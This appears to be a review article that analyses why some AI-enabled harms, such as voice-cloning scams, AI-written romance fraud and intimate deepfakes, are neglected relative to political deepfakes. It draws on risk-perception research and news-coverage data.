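# Why some AI harms are neglected in public and institutional risk assessment

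## What it means for an AI harm to be neglected

Some people use generative AI, which produces text, speech, pictures and video on request, to deceive, defraud or sexually abuse others. Journalists, researchers and regulators have limited time for these harms and divide it unevenly. Critics say that fake videos of politicians get far more attention than the damage they do would justify, and that cloned voices on phone calls, AI-written scam messages and fake nude pictures of private people get too little. Testing this claim requires comparing the attention each harm gets with the damage it does.

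An Irish case shows the kind of event that gets noticed. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a video styled as a bulletin from the national broadcaster, in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to quit the race. It drew almost 30,000 views in nearly 12 hours before Facebook took it down, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Connolly complained to regulators, according to *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that studies elections, records that she won in a landslide that week.

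In some scams, a grandparent gets a phone call and hears a grandchild crying and begging for money, but the voice is a copy that software made from a few seconds of audio. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) calls these distress scams. In complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), victims reported losing more than $5 million to them in 2025, and more than $632 million to investment scams that involved AI in some way (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of chats, each worded differently for its target. Raza (2026) points out in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that individual cases like these get little coverage. They mostly appear as totals in periodic reports.

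### The four media

Here, a medium is the form (text, voice, image or video) in which AI output reaches people. Some authors call this a "modality". A "deepfake" is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that passes for a real person or event. Most definitions exclude text.

In romance-baiting, a scammer builds a relationship over weeks of chat and then pushes a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports a blinded week-long trial in which an AI agent won more trust than human operators did.

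Voice harms come mostly from cloning, and Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes products whose safeguards users can easily bypass. Impostors copy people in authority as well as relatives. Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams* (2025) describes an attempt to reach powerful officials by posing as the US Secretary of State.

The most serious image harm is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent. Raza reports that fakes of this kind affected more than 500 schools and thousands of victims in South Korea in 2024, and that over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors.

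Deepfake videos show politicians and celebrities saying things they never said, and they can also fake a meeting. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic.

### Attention share, harm share and the ratio between them

Attention share is the part of all news stories, research papers or rules on a set of AI harms that goes to one of them. Harm share is the part of the total recorded harm (money lost, victims, images) that one medium accounts for. Neglect is an attention share well below the harm share, with no good reason for the gap. The simplest test divides one by the other:

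attention ratio = attention share ÷ harm share

Suppose newspapers run 200 stories in a year on AI fraud, and 30 of them (15%) concern cloned voices. If cloned voices account for 30% of the money lost to AI fraud, the ratio of their share of coverage to their share of losses is 0.5. Voice fraud then gets half as much coverage per dollar lost as AI fraud does on average. A ratio below 1 suggests neglect, and a ratio above 1 means that a type of fraud gets a larger share of coverage than of losses.

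The ratio is relative. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so whenever one medium falls below 1 another must be above it, even if all four deserve ten times the attention they get. The ratio can also change when attention doesn't. Medical researchers have used this kind of comparison for decades, and *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) matched 8.6 million papers to the diseases they dealt with. The mismatch between research and illness fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. When the team held each disease's share of research at its 1999 level and let only the pattern of illness change, they got almost the same curve, because research priorities had hardly changed.

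The method needs categories that mean the same thing on both sides of the division, and AI harms rarely fit them. News stories and papers can be sorted fairly well by medium, but harm records can't. The ten costliest crime types of 2025 in the IC3 brochure run from investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, to credit card and check fraud, at $282 million, and none of them is a medium. A single investment scam may use a fake celebrity video to attract the victim and a chatbot to keep the conversation going, and the FBI does not divide the loss between them. Raza's research categories also mix a kind of victim (public figures), a medium (voice) and a channel (messaging apps). The false Secretary of State would fit either of the first two.

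Measuring neglect also requires a common unit of harm. Medicine has the disability-adjusted life year, which counts the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. Nobody has built an equivalent that covers a stolen pension, a faked nude of a schoolgirl and a voter's lost trust in the news, and the choice of unit can reverse whether a harm looks neglected. Among the 22,364 complaints the FBI received in 2025 in which the victim mentioned AI, extortion made up 7.9% of complaints and 0.3% of the money lost. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, made up 0.6% of complaints and 3.4% of the money. If extortion got 2% of news coverage, its share of coverage divided by its share of harm would be about 0.25 counted in complaints and about 6 counted in dollars.

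Harm can be counted as what has already happened or as what someone expects to happen. Recorded harm is the more solid figure, but it reveals little about disasters that have yet to occur. Expected harm multiplies the size of an event by its probability, so a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss counts as $100 million a year. The probability of a video wrecking an election is a guess, and the expected harm depends mostly on that guess. Schmallenbach and colleagues say that a responsible research portfolio has to balance current burdens against future demands. They acknowledge that their measure rests on the value judgement that research ought to follow the burden of disease, and the attention ratio rests on the same judgement.

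### Public, research and institutional attention

Public attention to an AI harm means news coverage and what people worry about. Research attention means papers, datasets and grants. Institutional attention means laws, investigations, platform rules and the safety frameworks of AI companies. The three can differ sharply, so calling a harm neglected requires specifying who neglects it.

Intimate imagery is the clearest case of a harm that gets public attention but little research. In January 2026 Fortune reported on a British investigation into the social network X over allegedly illegal deepfakes, and said lawmakers and victims had criticised how its sister company xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot, Grok. Yet among 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, published from 2017 to 2025, Raza found one on intimate imagery of private people, against 276 on fake video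 of public figures and 111 on voice. Her sample favours machine-learning venues over the security and human-computer interaction conferences where work on victims is more likely to appear, so the true number is surely higher than one, but it would have to be enormously higher to show that researchers haven't neglected the subject.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compared the risks that developers name in the public fact sheets for their models with researchers' lists of risks and with recorded incidents. Developers focused on technical problems such as bias, while researchers focused on broader effects on society. Both groups under-represented malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of the incidents. The incidents come from a database that volunteers compile from news reports, so they reflect press attention as well as harm.

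### What looks like neglect and may not be

A harm may get little attention because it is small. That is correct prioritising, and a list of "overlooked" risks that doesn't check for it will fill up with trivial ones. A reputation for being neglected is a poor guide, even for infectious diseases, where the data are much better than for AI harms. In *Research intensity for neglected tropical diseases and other infectious diseases*, Komorizono, Tamaki and colleagues (2026) predicted how many papers each of 67 infectious diseases should attract from the burden it causes, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers. For 2020–2023, the diseases that health agencies officially list as neglected did no worse, as a group, than the rest. Only paratyphoid fever, which isn't on the list, fell significantly short.

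Missing data is harder to deal with because it can make a large harm look small. The FBI tied $632 million of investment losses to AI out of a total above $8 billion, and concluded that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Someone who has chatted for weeks with a fluent stranger has no obvious reason to suspect a machine, so this undercounting may be worst for text, though nobody can say by how much. In medicine, *Quantifying the Lack of Scientific Interest in Neglected Tropical Diseases* (Vanderelst and Speybroeck, 2010) notes an argument that official figures systematically underestimate the burden of diseases of the very poor, which then seem to merit little research. Komorizono and colleagues had to leave out yaws and Buruli ulcer because they lacked reliable estimates. Missing records are likewise not evidence that an AI harm is either neglected or harmless.

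The third possibility is that people have deliberately chosen to prepare for a rare catastrophe. Raza calls this the strongest objection to her own case. There is no documented instance of a fake video deciding a result in the 2024 elections, but that does not rule out a bad election cycle in 2028. She replies that precaution can justify some of the effort spent on political video, but cannot by itself justify most of it while larger harms get too little attention. Her reply is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, which she does not estimate.

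Preparation can also distort the ratio of attention to harm. If defences work, harm falls and the ratio rises, so a well-defended medium can seem to get too much attention. Raza considers whether detection research prevented a disaster in 2024 and finds little sign that it did, because journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught most of the fakes without its help. The ratio can still mislead wherever attention does reduce harm.

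### Why "similar severity" is the hardest part

An early Axios report, *Defending against audio deepfakes before it's too late*, called audio the "forgotten step-sibling" of video, with less attention "despite a comparable potential for harm". Lyu told Axios in that report that indistinguishable cloned voices were probably a couple of years away. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) has since written that voice cloning crossed the "indistinguishable threshold".

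Many theories try to explain why attention might not match actual harm. For example, people may focus on vivid, easily remembered examples, or newsrooms and agencies may amplify some hazards and play down others. All of these theories assume that the harms really are comparable, which is the part with the least evidence.

One reason is missing data on exposure, meaning how many people or interactions a harm could have reached. Without it, a total can't be turned into a rate. Five million dollars in distress-scam losses could have come from a thousand cloned calls or from a million, and the average loss per call would be a thousand times higher in the first case. For the Connolly video, the number of views is on record, but nobody knows how many viewers believed it or changed their vote.

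The harm caused by AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Fraudsters were impersonating grandchildren long before voice cloning, and some of today's victims would have lost their money to a human impersonator anyway. A complaint form records the loss but not whether it would have happened without AI.

Expert ratings are the obvious way to judge severity separately from public attention. For *The Verification Crisis*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 21 specialists, about two thirds of them from Europe, to rate the threat from each medium on a scale from 1 to 7. Video scored 6.4, text 6.1, voice 5.9 and images 5.8. These close scores are only weak evidence of similar severity, because the panel was small and partly recruited by referral, the team ran no significance tests, and every score was near the top of the scale, which left little room for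 differences to appear. A bigger problem is that a 7 meant a severe risk "to information integrity", which describes political lies well but sexual abuse badly. Images came last on that scale, yet Raza judges peer-made intimate imagery, much of it still pictures, to be the largest deepfake harm by number of victims. Experts also read the news, so their ratings may partly reflect the public attention they are meant to be independent of.

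A harm can sometimes be called neglected without comparing it to one of equal severity. If one harm costs more money than another, hurts more people and does worse damage to each of them, it is the larger harm however those measures are weighted, and it should not be getting less attention without a reason. When the measures conflict, as they do for extortion and business email compromise, someone has to decide how to weigh a teenager's humiliation against financial loss. Raza does not do this. She claims only that observed harm lies mainly in intimate imagery, voice scams and content passed between peers, and she offers no total.

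## Theories of why attention and risk diverge

Psychologists first measured the gap between attention and harm by studying causes of death. Deaths from different causes, such as tornadoes and strokes, can be counted in the same unit, while AI harms have no common unit. The theories that came from this work, and from related research on news and regulation, overlap considerably. They all predate generative AI, so applying them to cloned voices and chatbots is an extrapolation.

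### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is easier to think of words that start with K than words with K as the third letter.

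In another of their experiments, volunteers listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. One group then wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the other 20. A different group judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. If the same effect applies to AI fakes, a few forged videos of presidents will seem more numerous than a larger number of fakes of people who aren't famous.

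Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested the idea on real hazards. They chose 41 causes of death from US statistics, told students the yearly toll of one of them (50,000 for motor accidents, or 1,000 for electrocution) and asked for estimates of the rest. The estimates rose with the true numbers, but too slowly, so students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also misjudged some causes in ways this general pattern didn't explain. They estimated that homicide killed almost as many people as stroke, which actually killed 11 times as many. In another experiment, which compared causes in pairs, students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which was 20 times deadlier. The overestimated causes were mostly dramatic, and the underestimated ones were mostly what the team called quiet killers, such as diabetes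 and asthma.

The team then examined 184 days of the local newspaper. Nineteen of the 41 causes of death never appeared in it, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. Combs and Slovic (1979) repeated the count with two newspapers on opposite coasts, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarised the result. Disease killed almost 100 times as many Americans as homicide did, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease. People's estimates of deaths correlated with the number of deaths the papers reported at about 0.70. With the true death rates held constant, the correlations were 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues did not blame the newspapers, because editors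 may also cover what readers already consider important.

Telling people about the bias did little to help them correct it. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed volunteers 19 pairs that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with the students' answers, and asked them to do better. They also told one group how publicity and vivid memories distort such estimates. That group improved on the earlier answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for volunteers who weren't told. Warning the specialists on Loth and colleagues' panel about slanted news coverage might therefore not have removed its effect on their ratings.

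Leaving items off a list can distort expert judgement too. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each one was to blame. When the researchers removed three main branches, the share that people gave to "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold, from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with around 15 years of experience did almost as badly. A company whose risk list omits AI-written romance fraud, for example, could easily underestimate that risk in the same way, and its staff would not notice that anything was missing.

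News coverage of causes of death remains skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of US deaths in 2023 with how often the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website mentioned them. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of those deaths and got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half. The three outlets differ politically but gave each cause a similar share of coverage. In the New York Times, cancer's share of coverage was about 0.15 times its share of deaths, while homicide's was 43 times and terrorism's over 18,000 times.

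That last figure reflects how the ratio is calculated as much as what the newspaper covered. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, and dividing by so few deaths gives a very large number. In a year like 2001, with about 3,000 deaths, the same coverage would have produced a ratio of roughly 100. Our World in Data also put terrorism on the list because the media often cover it, so the list was bound to contain an extreme case. Any harm from political deepfakes may also fall in a few bad years, and a ratio from a quiet year would make the attention they get look absurd.

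The claim that skewed news coverage distorts people's judgement of risk is much shakier than textbooks suggest. The best-known evidence for it, a 1978 American study that collected both estimates of deaths and data on media coverage, has not held up well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) searched for repeats of the study and found two, one German and one Swiss. Media coverage favoured dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only the American estimates showed the matching error. When Pachur pooled the three studies, the data were about seven times as likely if people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes equally as if they misjudged them unequally. The samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and Pachur compared rank orders, which can miss finer distortions.

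The number of people in their own social circle who had died of each cause did predict people's estimates in all three countries. Pachur suggests that people discount examples they know only from the media. Judging risk by one's social circle works less well for AI harms, because it depends on friends and relatives talking about what happened to them. A family hears about a cousin's heart attack, but a cousin who sent his savings to a chatbot posing as a girlfriend may tell nobody, and then his case reaches neither his family nor the news.

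Pachur tested estimates of frequency and says the results leave open whether the media affect people's level of concern. Our World in Data cites a 2024 survey in which 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were highly concerned about crime, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. This is weak evidence of an effect, since people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason both to worry and to follow the news.

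### Dread and the unknown

Two hazards that kill the same number of people can frighten the public very differently. Slovic and his collaborators studied why by asking people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new, voluntary or deadly they are, which is known as the psychometric approach. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews about a decade of this work. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths fairly closely, but the lay rankings did not. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths moderately well when asked, so their rankings differed because they meant something other than yearly deaths by "risk".

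When people rated 81 hazards, most of these qualities varied together in two groups, which Slovic called dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people feel they cannot control it, if it could kill many at once, or if the people it endangers are not the ones who benefit. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by science. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Unknown risk had less influence on these judgments.

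Slovic also explained that a minor accident in an unfamiliar technology can alarm a whole country if people take it as a warning of worse to come. His main example was the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but was enormously expensive for the nuclear industry. By contrast, a train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because everyone understands trains.

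Placing the four media on these two scales takes some guesswork. Fake video of a politician looks high on both, since it is new, voters can do little about it, and a corrupted election harms everyone at once. Fake nude images score high on dread because the victims are often children who had no say, and the people who enjoy the pictures are not the ones who suffer. A cloned voice is new and hard to detect, but it probably scores lower on dread because scammers use it to rob one family at a time, and a family can agree on a password. Text probably seems the least frightening because people have had scam emails for decades and tend to believe that they would spot one.

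Harm done through text is harder to explain. When an AI poses as a friendly stranger, the victim cannot see that it is a machine, and the damage takes weeks to appear. Invisible and delayed hazards rank higher on Slovic's unknown scale, which should make people worry more, but the availability heuristic implies that people will not think much about a harm they never noticed. Both can be true, as with radiation, which is invisible and which people fear only because scientists told them it was there.

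Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that the psychometric approach explains much less than it seems to. Slovic's group mostly analysed averages across people, which hide how much individuals disagree. In data on individuals, the standard qualities accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. This weakens forecasts of what a particular person will fear, but it matters less for forecasts about newspapers and governments, which respond to the public as a whole.

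Dread is sometimes a good reason to give a harm more attention than its measured toll suggests, so a gap between attention and measured harm does not always show that other harms are neglected. Slovic did not think lay people were simply mistaken about risk. They care about consent, fairness and the safety of children, which a count of deaths or dollars leaves out. If that is right, faked nudes of schoolgirls deserve more attention than their recorded numbers imply, and so, perhaps, do forged videos that could deprive a whole electorate of a fair election.

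### From an event to its ripple effects

Hazards that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and serious economic damage. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework to explain this, using terms borrowed from electronics.

The process starts with an event or a report of one. People pick out some of its features and form a message about what it means, called a signal in the framework. The signal then passes through stations, which Kasperson and colleagues say include the scientists who communicate a risk assessment, the news media, cultural groups and networks of friends. Each station can strengthen the signal, weaken it or change its content. A signal tends to gain strength when there is a lot of information about it, when people dispute that information, when someone tells the story dramatically, and when the event stands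 for something larger. The people who receive the signal then act on it, for instance by boycotting a product, protesting or demanding a new law. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, stresses that the ripple effects of these actions can spread far beyond the initial event. They can reach companies and places that had no part in it.

A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia followed the whole sequence. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died within weeks. More than 100,000 others queued for radiation checks, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil avoided farm produce from the entire state.

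The risk from the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly in Ireland was only partly amplified. The bulletin was a single Facebook post, but it had a more alarming implication, that anybody could now forge the national broadcaster's news in the last days of a campaign. Journalists, regulators and the OECD's monitor all drew attention to it, but the wider effects were modest.

The middle of the chain has experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about either a highly dreaded topic or a less dreaded one, and had each person pass a message on to the next. The messages contained more negative statements as they were passed along, especially on the dreaded topic. Showing people the original information again along the way did not remove this bias.

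Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, looked for amplification in the news as a whole. Most earlier studies had searched for one hazard by name, which shows a rise in coverage but gives nothing to compare it with. Bryce and colleagues instead searched for general risk words and collected 271,854 US articles from 2000 to 2021. Fourteen events stood out from ordinary risk news. Two of them, the War on Terror and COVID-19, set off surges that spread from one category of news into others.

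### Attenuation and hidden hazards

Attenuation is the same process in reverse. Stations drop a signal or tone it down, so a real hazard draws little concern. Indoor radon and smoking are the standard examples. Bryce and colleagues point out that news outlets can attenuate a risk by playing it down, giving it little detail or not reporting it, and that their reasons may be unrelated to the risk. For example, an editor may pass over a story because a rival had it first. COVID-19 also reduced coverage of other risks, an effect that Bryce and colleagues believe nobody had demonstrated with data before. A war or an epidemic could push an AI harm out of the news in the same way.

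News of a cloned-voice scam can be lost at several points. The grandmother who paid may be too ashamed to tell her children. If she does tell them, they may call the bank, where the loss is one disputed transfer among thousands. If she complains to the FBI, her case becomes a small part of an annual total. The story goes uncovered because reporters never hear it, not because they judge it unimportant. With the Connolly video, by contrast, everything was public from the start.

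Roger and Jeanne Kasperson gave a fuller account of attenuation in *Hidden Hazards* (1991), an essay on why some dangers pass unnoticed until they have become disasters. They distinguished five kinds:

- Global elusive hazards cross borders and work through such tangled chains of causes that no single authority takes charge of them.
- Ideological hazards sit inside values that a society does not like to question, so people play down the damage and play up the benefits.
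- Marginal hazards fall on people at the edges of a society or an economy, whom those at the centre seldom see.
- Amplification-driven hazards do much of their damage through secondary effects that ordinary risk assessments leave out.
- Value-threatening hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than anyone can organise a response.

Several of these fit AI harms fairly well. Romance-baiting is global and elusive, since the operators, the victims and the money are often in different countries. Schoolgirls and lonely pensioners are marginal in the Kaspersons' sense because, unlike a politician whose face appears in a fake video, they have no press officers and no direct line to a regulator.

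The Kaspersons' five categories of hidden hazard also fit harms that are not hidden. Forged political videos, for example, would count as a value-threatening hazard because they threaten the value people place on recorded evidence and spread faster than institutions respond. Such a list can also include only hazards that somebody has already noticed, so it is a poor sample of those that stay hidden. The categories can suggest where to look, but a harm that fits one of them may still be getting all the attention it deserves.

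### Campaigners and the news agenda

Stations in the amplification framework mostly react to signals that reach them, but some people set out to produce signals. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, combined the availability heuristic with people's tendency to copy one another. When someone voices a fear, it becomes easier for others to bring to mind, so it seems more plausible and more people voice it. Some join in because they take other people's concern as evidence that the danger is real, while others have private doubts but don't want to look callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this process an availability cascade, and activists who deliberately set one off "availability entrepreneurs". Their leading case was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s helped to bring about a costly national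 clean-up law, although the evidence of harm to residents' health was disputed.

Slovic and colleagues described something similar in 1980. Scientists working on recombinant DNA had publicly raised some remote dangers of their own research and won praise for it. As the debate went on, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists soon regretted raising them.

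Many people and companies could act as entrepreneurs for AI harms. Companies that sell deepfake detectors gain from fear of deepfakes, and politicians have a personal stake because deepfakes can target them. Parents of victims also campaign, and they are the most likely to start a cascade about a harm that the news has missed. A cascade looks much the same whether or not the danger is real, so a fast rise in concern may mean that campaigners have frightened people needlessly or that they have finally drawn attention to a real danger. The theory can't be used to tell which without independent evidence of harm.

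Research on agenda-setting provides the last link, between news coverage and what the public thinks is important. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared their answers with how much space their news sources gave each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967. The agenda-setting claim concerns only what people think about, not what they conclude, so Pachur's findings don't contradict it. Someone may know that few people die in terrorist attacks and still name terrorism as a national problem because it is on the news every night.

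A correlation among a hundred people in one town could run in either direction, as critics have said from the start. Later experiments supported the view that news coverage affects which problems people consider important. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) showed volunteers edited television bulletins over a week, and those who saw extra stories about a problem came to rate it as more important. Funkhouser's *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) bears more directly on neglect because it compared US news coverage with both opinion polls and official statistics on the problems themselves. The polls tracked the coverage closely, but the coverage tracked the statistics poorly, and stories about the Vietnam War and campus unrest peaked before the events did.

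### Can anyone test social amplification?

Of all these theories, social amplification has drawn the most persistent criticism, and two of the complaints apply directly to AI.

One criticism is that the framework can explain any outcome. If cloned voices get heavy coverage, some station amplified the signal, and if they get little, some station attenuated it. Bryce and colleagues note that researchers still lack clear criteria for judging whether amplification has happened. The Kaspersons, Pidgeon and Slovic more or less accepted the point in their 2003 review of the framework's first fifteen years. They replied that it had never been a theory that one experiment could refute, and that its purpose was to bring scattered findings together and make more specific theories compete. That is a fair defence, but it means nobody can cite the framework itself as evidence that people neglect a harm.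 Any such evidence has to come from the specific claims inside it, such as the claim that dread makes messages more negative as people pass them on.

The other complaint is that an amplifier needs an original signal, so calling a public reaction amplified implies that somebody, presumably an expert, knows the true size of the risk. Rayner objected to the electronic metaphor in a commentary published the same year as the framework. Defenders answer that risk is partly a real threat of harm and partly a product of culture and experience. On this view, experts are amplification stations too, attending to some features of a hazard and ignoring others. The framework describes how expert and public judgements come to differ without assuming that the experts are right.

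The objection has limited force for causes of death, because Lichtenstein and colleagues could look up how many people died of a stroke, though even they suspected that official records undercount suicide. It is much more serious for AI harms, where the nearest thing to a true figure is a count of complaints, which itself depends on attention. Someone who has read about voice cloning is more likely to realise afterwards that the voice on the phone was a copy, and to mention AI when filling in the complaint form. Publicity therefore raises the recorded harm of whatever it covers, so the measured ratio of attention to harm will tend to look more even across harms than it is.

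### What the theories predict for AI harms

None of the theories deals much with media as such. A video attracts attention because it tends to come with other features, such as a famous face or a definite date, so the predictions below concern features of harms. "High" means an attention ratio well above 1, and "low" means one well below 1.

| Feature of the harm | Predicted attention | Reason | AI example |
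|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists can show it | High | Vivid examples come to mind easily | A forged news bulletin |
| The target is famous | High | People remember famous names and overcount them | A false Secretary of State |
| It happens as a single event | High | It gives reporters a headline and a date | The Arup video call |
| It is new | High | People read it as a warning of worse to come | An early voice-cloning fraud |
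| It happens in private | Low | The signal reaches few stations | A distress call to a grandparent |
| It builds up gradually | Low | On no particular day does it become news | Weeks of romance-baiting |
| It consists of text | Low | Nobody can broadcast a striking clip of it | AI-written scam messages |
| It embarrasses the victim | Low | Victims keep quiet | A faked nude, or a fake lover |

The predictions about fame and gradual harm rest on comparatively direct evidence. Those about text and embarrassment are inferences from the general mechanisms and deserve less confidence. The table mainly concerns public attention, and researchers may have more practical reasons for their choices. For example, footage of politicians is free and plentiful, whereas a laboratory cannot lawfully collect faked nudes of schoolgirls to train a detector.

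Most notorious deepfake videos have all four attention-getting features, so comparing video with text will not show which feature draws the coverage. Cases with only some of the features are more useful. The impersonation of the Secretary of State had a famous target but no pictures, and it still made news. If cases like that get as much coverage as comparable videos, fame is the decisive feature. Intimate imagery is highly visual, but newspapers cannot print it and victims often want nobody to know. Availability would therefore suggest low coverage, while Slovic's dread factor would suggest high coverage when the victims are children. This is one of the few cases where the theories make different predictions.

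The most telling case for the theories in this section is suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Our World in Data observes that people who die of common diseases become mere numbers in the news, while those who die in rare events have a face, a name and a story that a reporter can tell. These suicides fit the second description, even though the harm comes through text, builds up over months and happens in private. There is a victim with a photograph, grieving parents who are willing to speak, a date and an alarming new technology. Often there is a transcript that a reporter can quote, and families have already sued chatbot companies over such deaths. All of the theories therefore predict heavy coverage, probably heavier than for text fraud that harms thousands of people, whereas a simple rule that people ignore text harms would predict silence. Light coverage of these deaths would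 count against the theories, as would heavy coverage of text fraud without any named victims.

Harms also get less coverage as their novelty wears off. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day, but the headline would be the same every day. If voice cloning follows that pattern, the first frauds will have drawn heavy coverage and later ones progressively less, even as losses grow. The attention ratio for voice cloning should then fall each year, so a study of early coverage alone would miss the neglect.

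## What the news covers and what the public fears

News outlets reported about 92 AI incidents a month in 2022 and about 324 a month in 2025, according to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, took the figures from the same monitor that logged the Connolly video.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counts events rather than news stories. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that report the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the groups into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could) and unrelated events, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. A forged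 video of a president reported by a thousand newspapers therefore counts once, and so does a cloned-voice fraud reported by one local paper. This is a serious drawback for measuring attention, because the count doesn't reflect how much more coverage the video received.

News about AI in general also grew over these years. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that articles with AI as a main subject were rare in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal until 2015, peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose sharply in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the same monitor, called the share stable. Either way, the tripling doesn't suggest that journalists have become more interested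 in AI harms than in other AI stories.

The OECD also sorted the events into 14 themes and tracked each theme's share over time. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) lists synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and labour-market disruption among the themes with growing coverage. Other themes' shares fell, but a theme's share can fall while its number of events rises. A theme that went from 10% of 92 events to 5% of 324 would still have grown from about 9 events to about 16.

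These themes don't group harms by medium. A cloned voice, a faked nude and a forged bulletin could all go under synthetic media, while a chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of his savings would more naturally go under fraud. The breakdown therefore can't show whether coverage of voice cloning declines as the crime becomes familiar.

### AI risks in six countries' news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines the harms described in news stories about AI. The researchers searched GDELT, a public index of world news, for 40 AI-related terms and got 921,057 links to English-language articles that outlets in six countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. Removing aggregators and press-release sites left 178,172 links, but the team could download only 31,252 of the articles because the rest had disappeared or were behind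 paywalls. OpenAI's GPT-4o then identified 12,385 articles that described a harmful effect of AI, summarised the effects and put each one into one of seven risk categories. On 300 effects that the team had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 on the F1 measure, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. The table shows the four categories for which Allaham and colleagues give a figure for every country. One article can fall into several categories.

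| Share of articles on AI harm (%) | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

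In the sample as a whole, socioeconomic and environmental harm came first and misuse, meaning people using AI to hurt others, came second. That order mostly reflects US coverage, since US outlets supplied 7,893 of the 12,385 articles and misuse came first in four of the other five countries. Journalists clearly do not ignore misuse, which features in about a third of their articles on AI harm.

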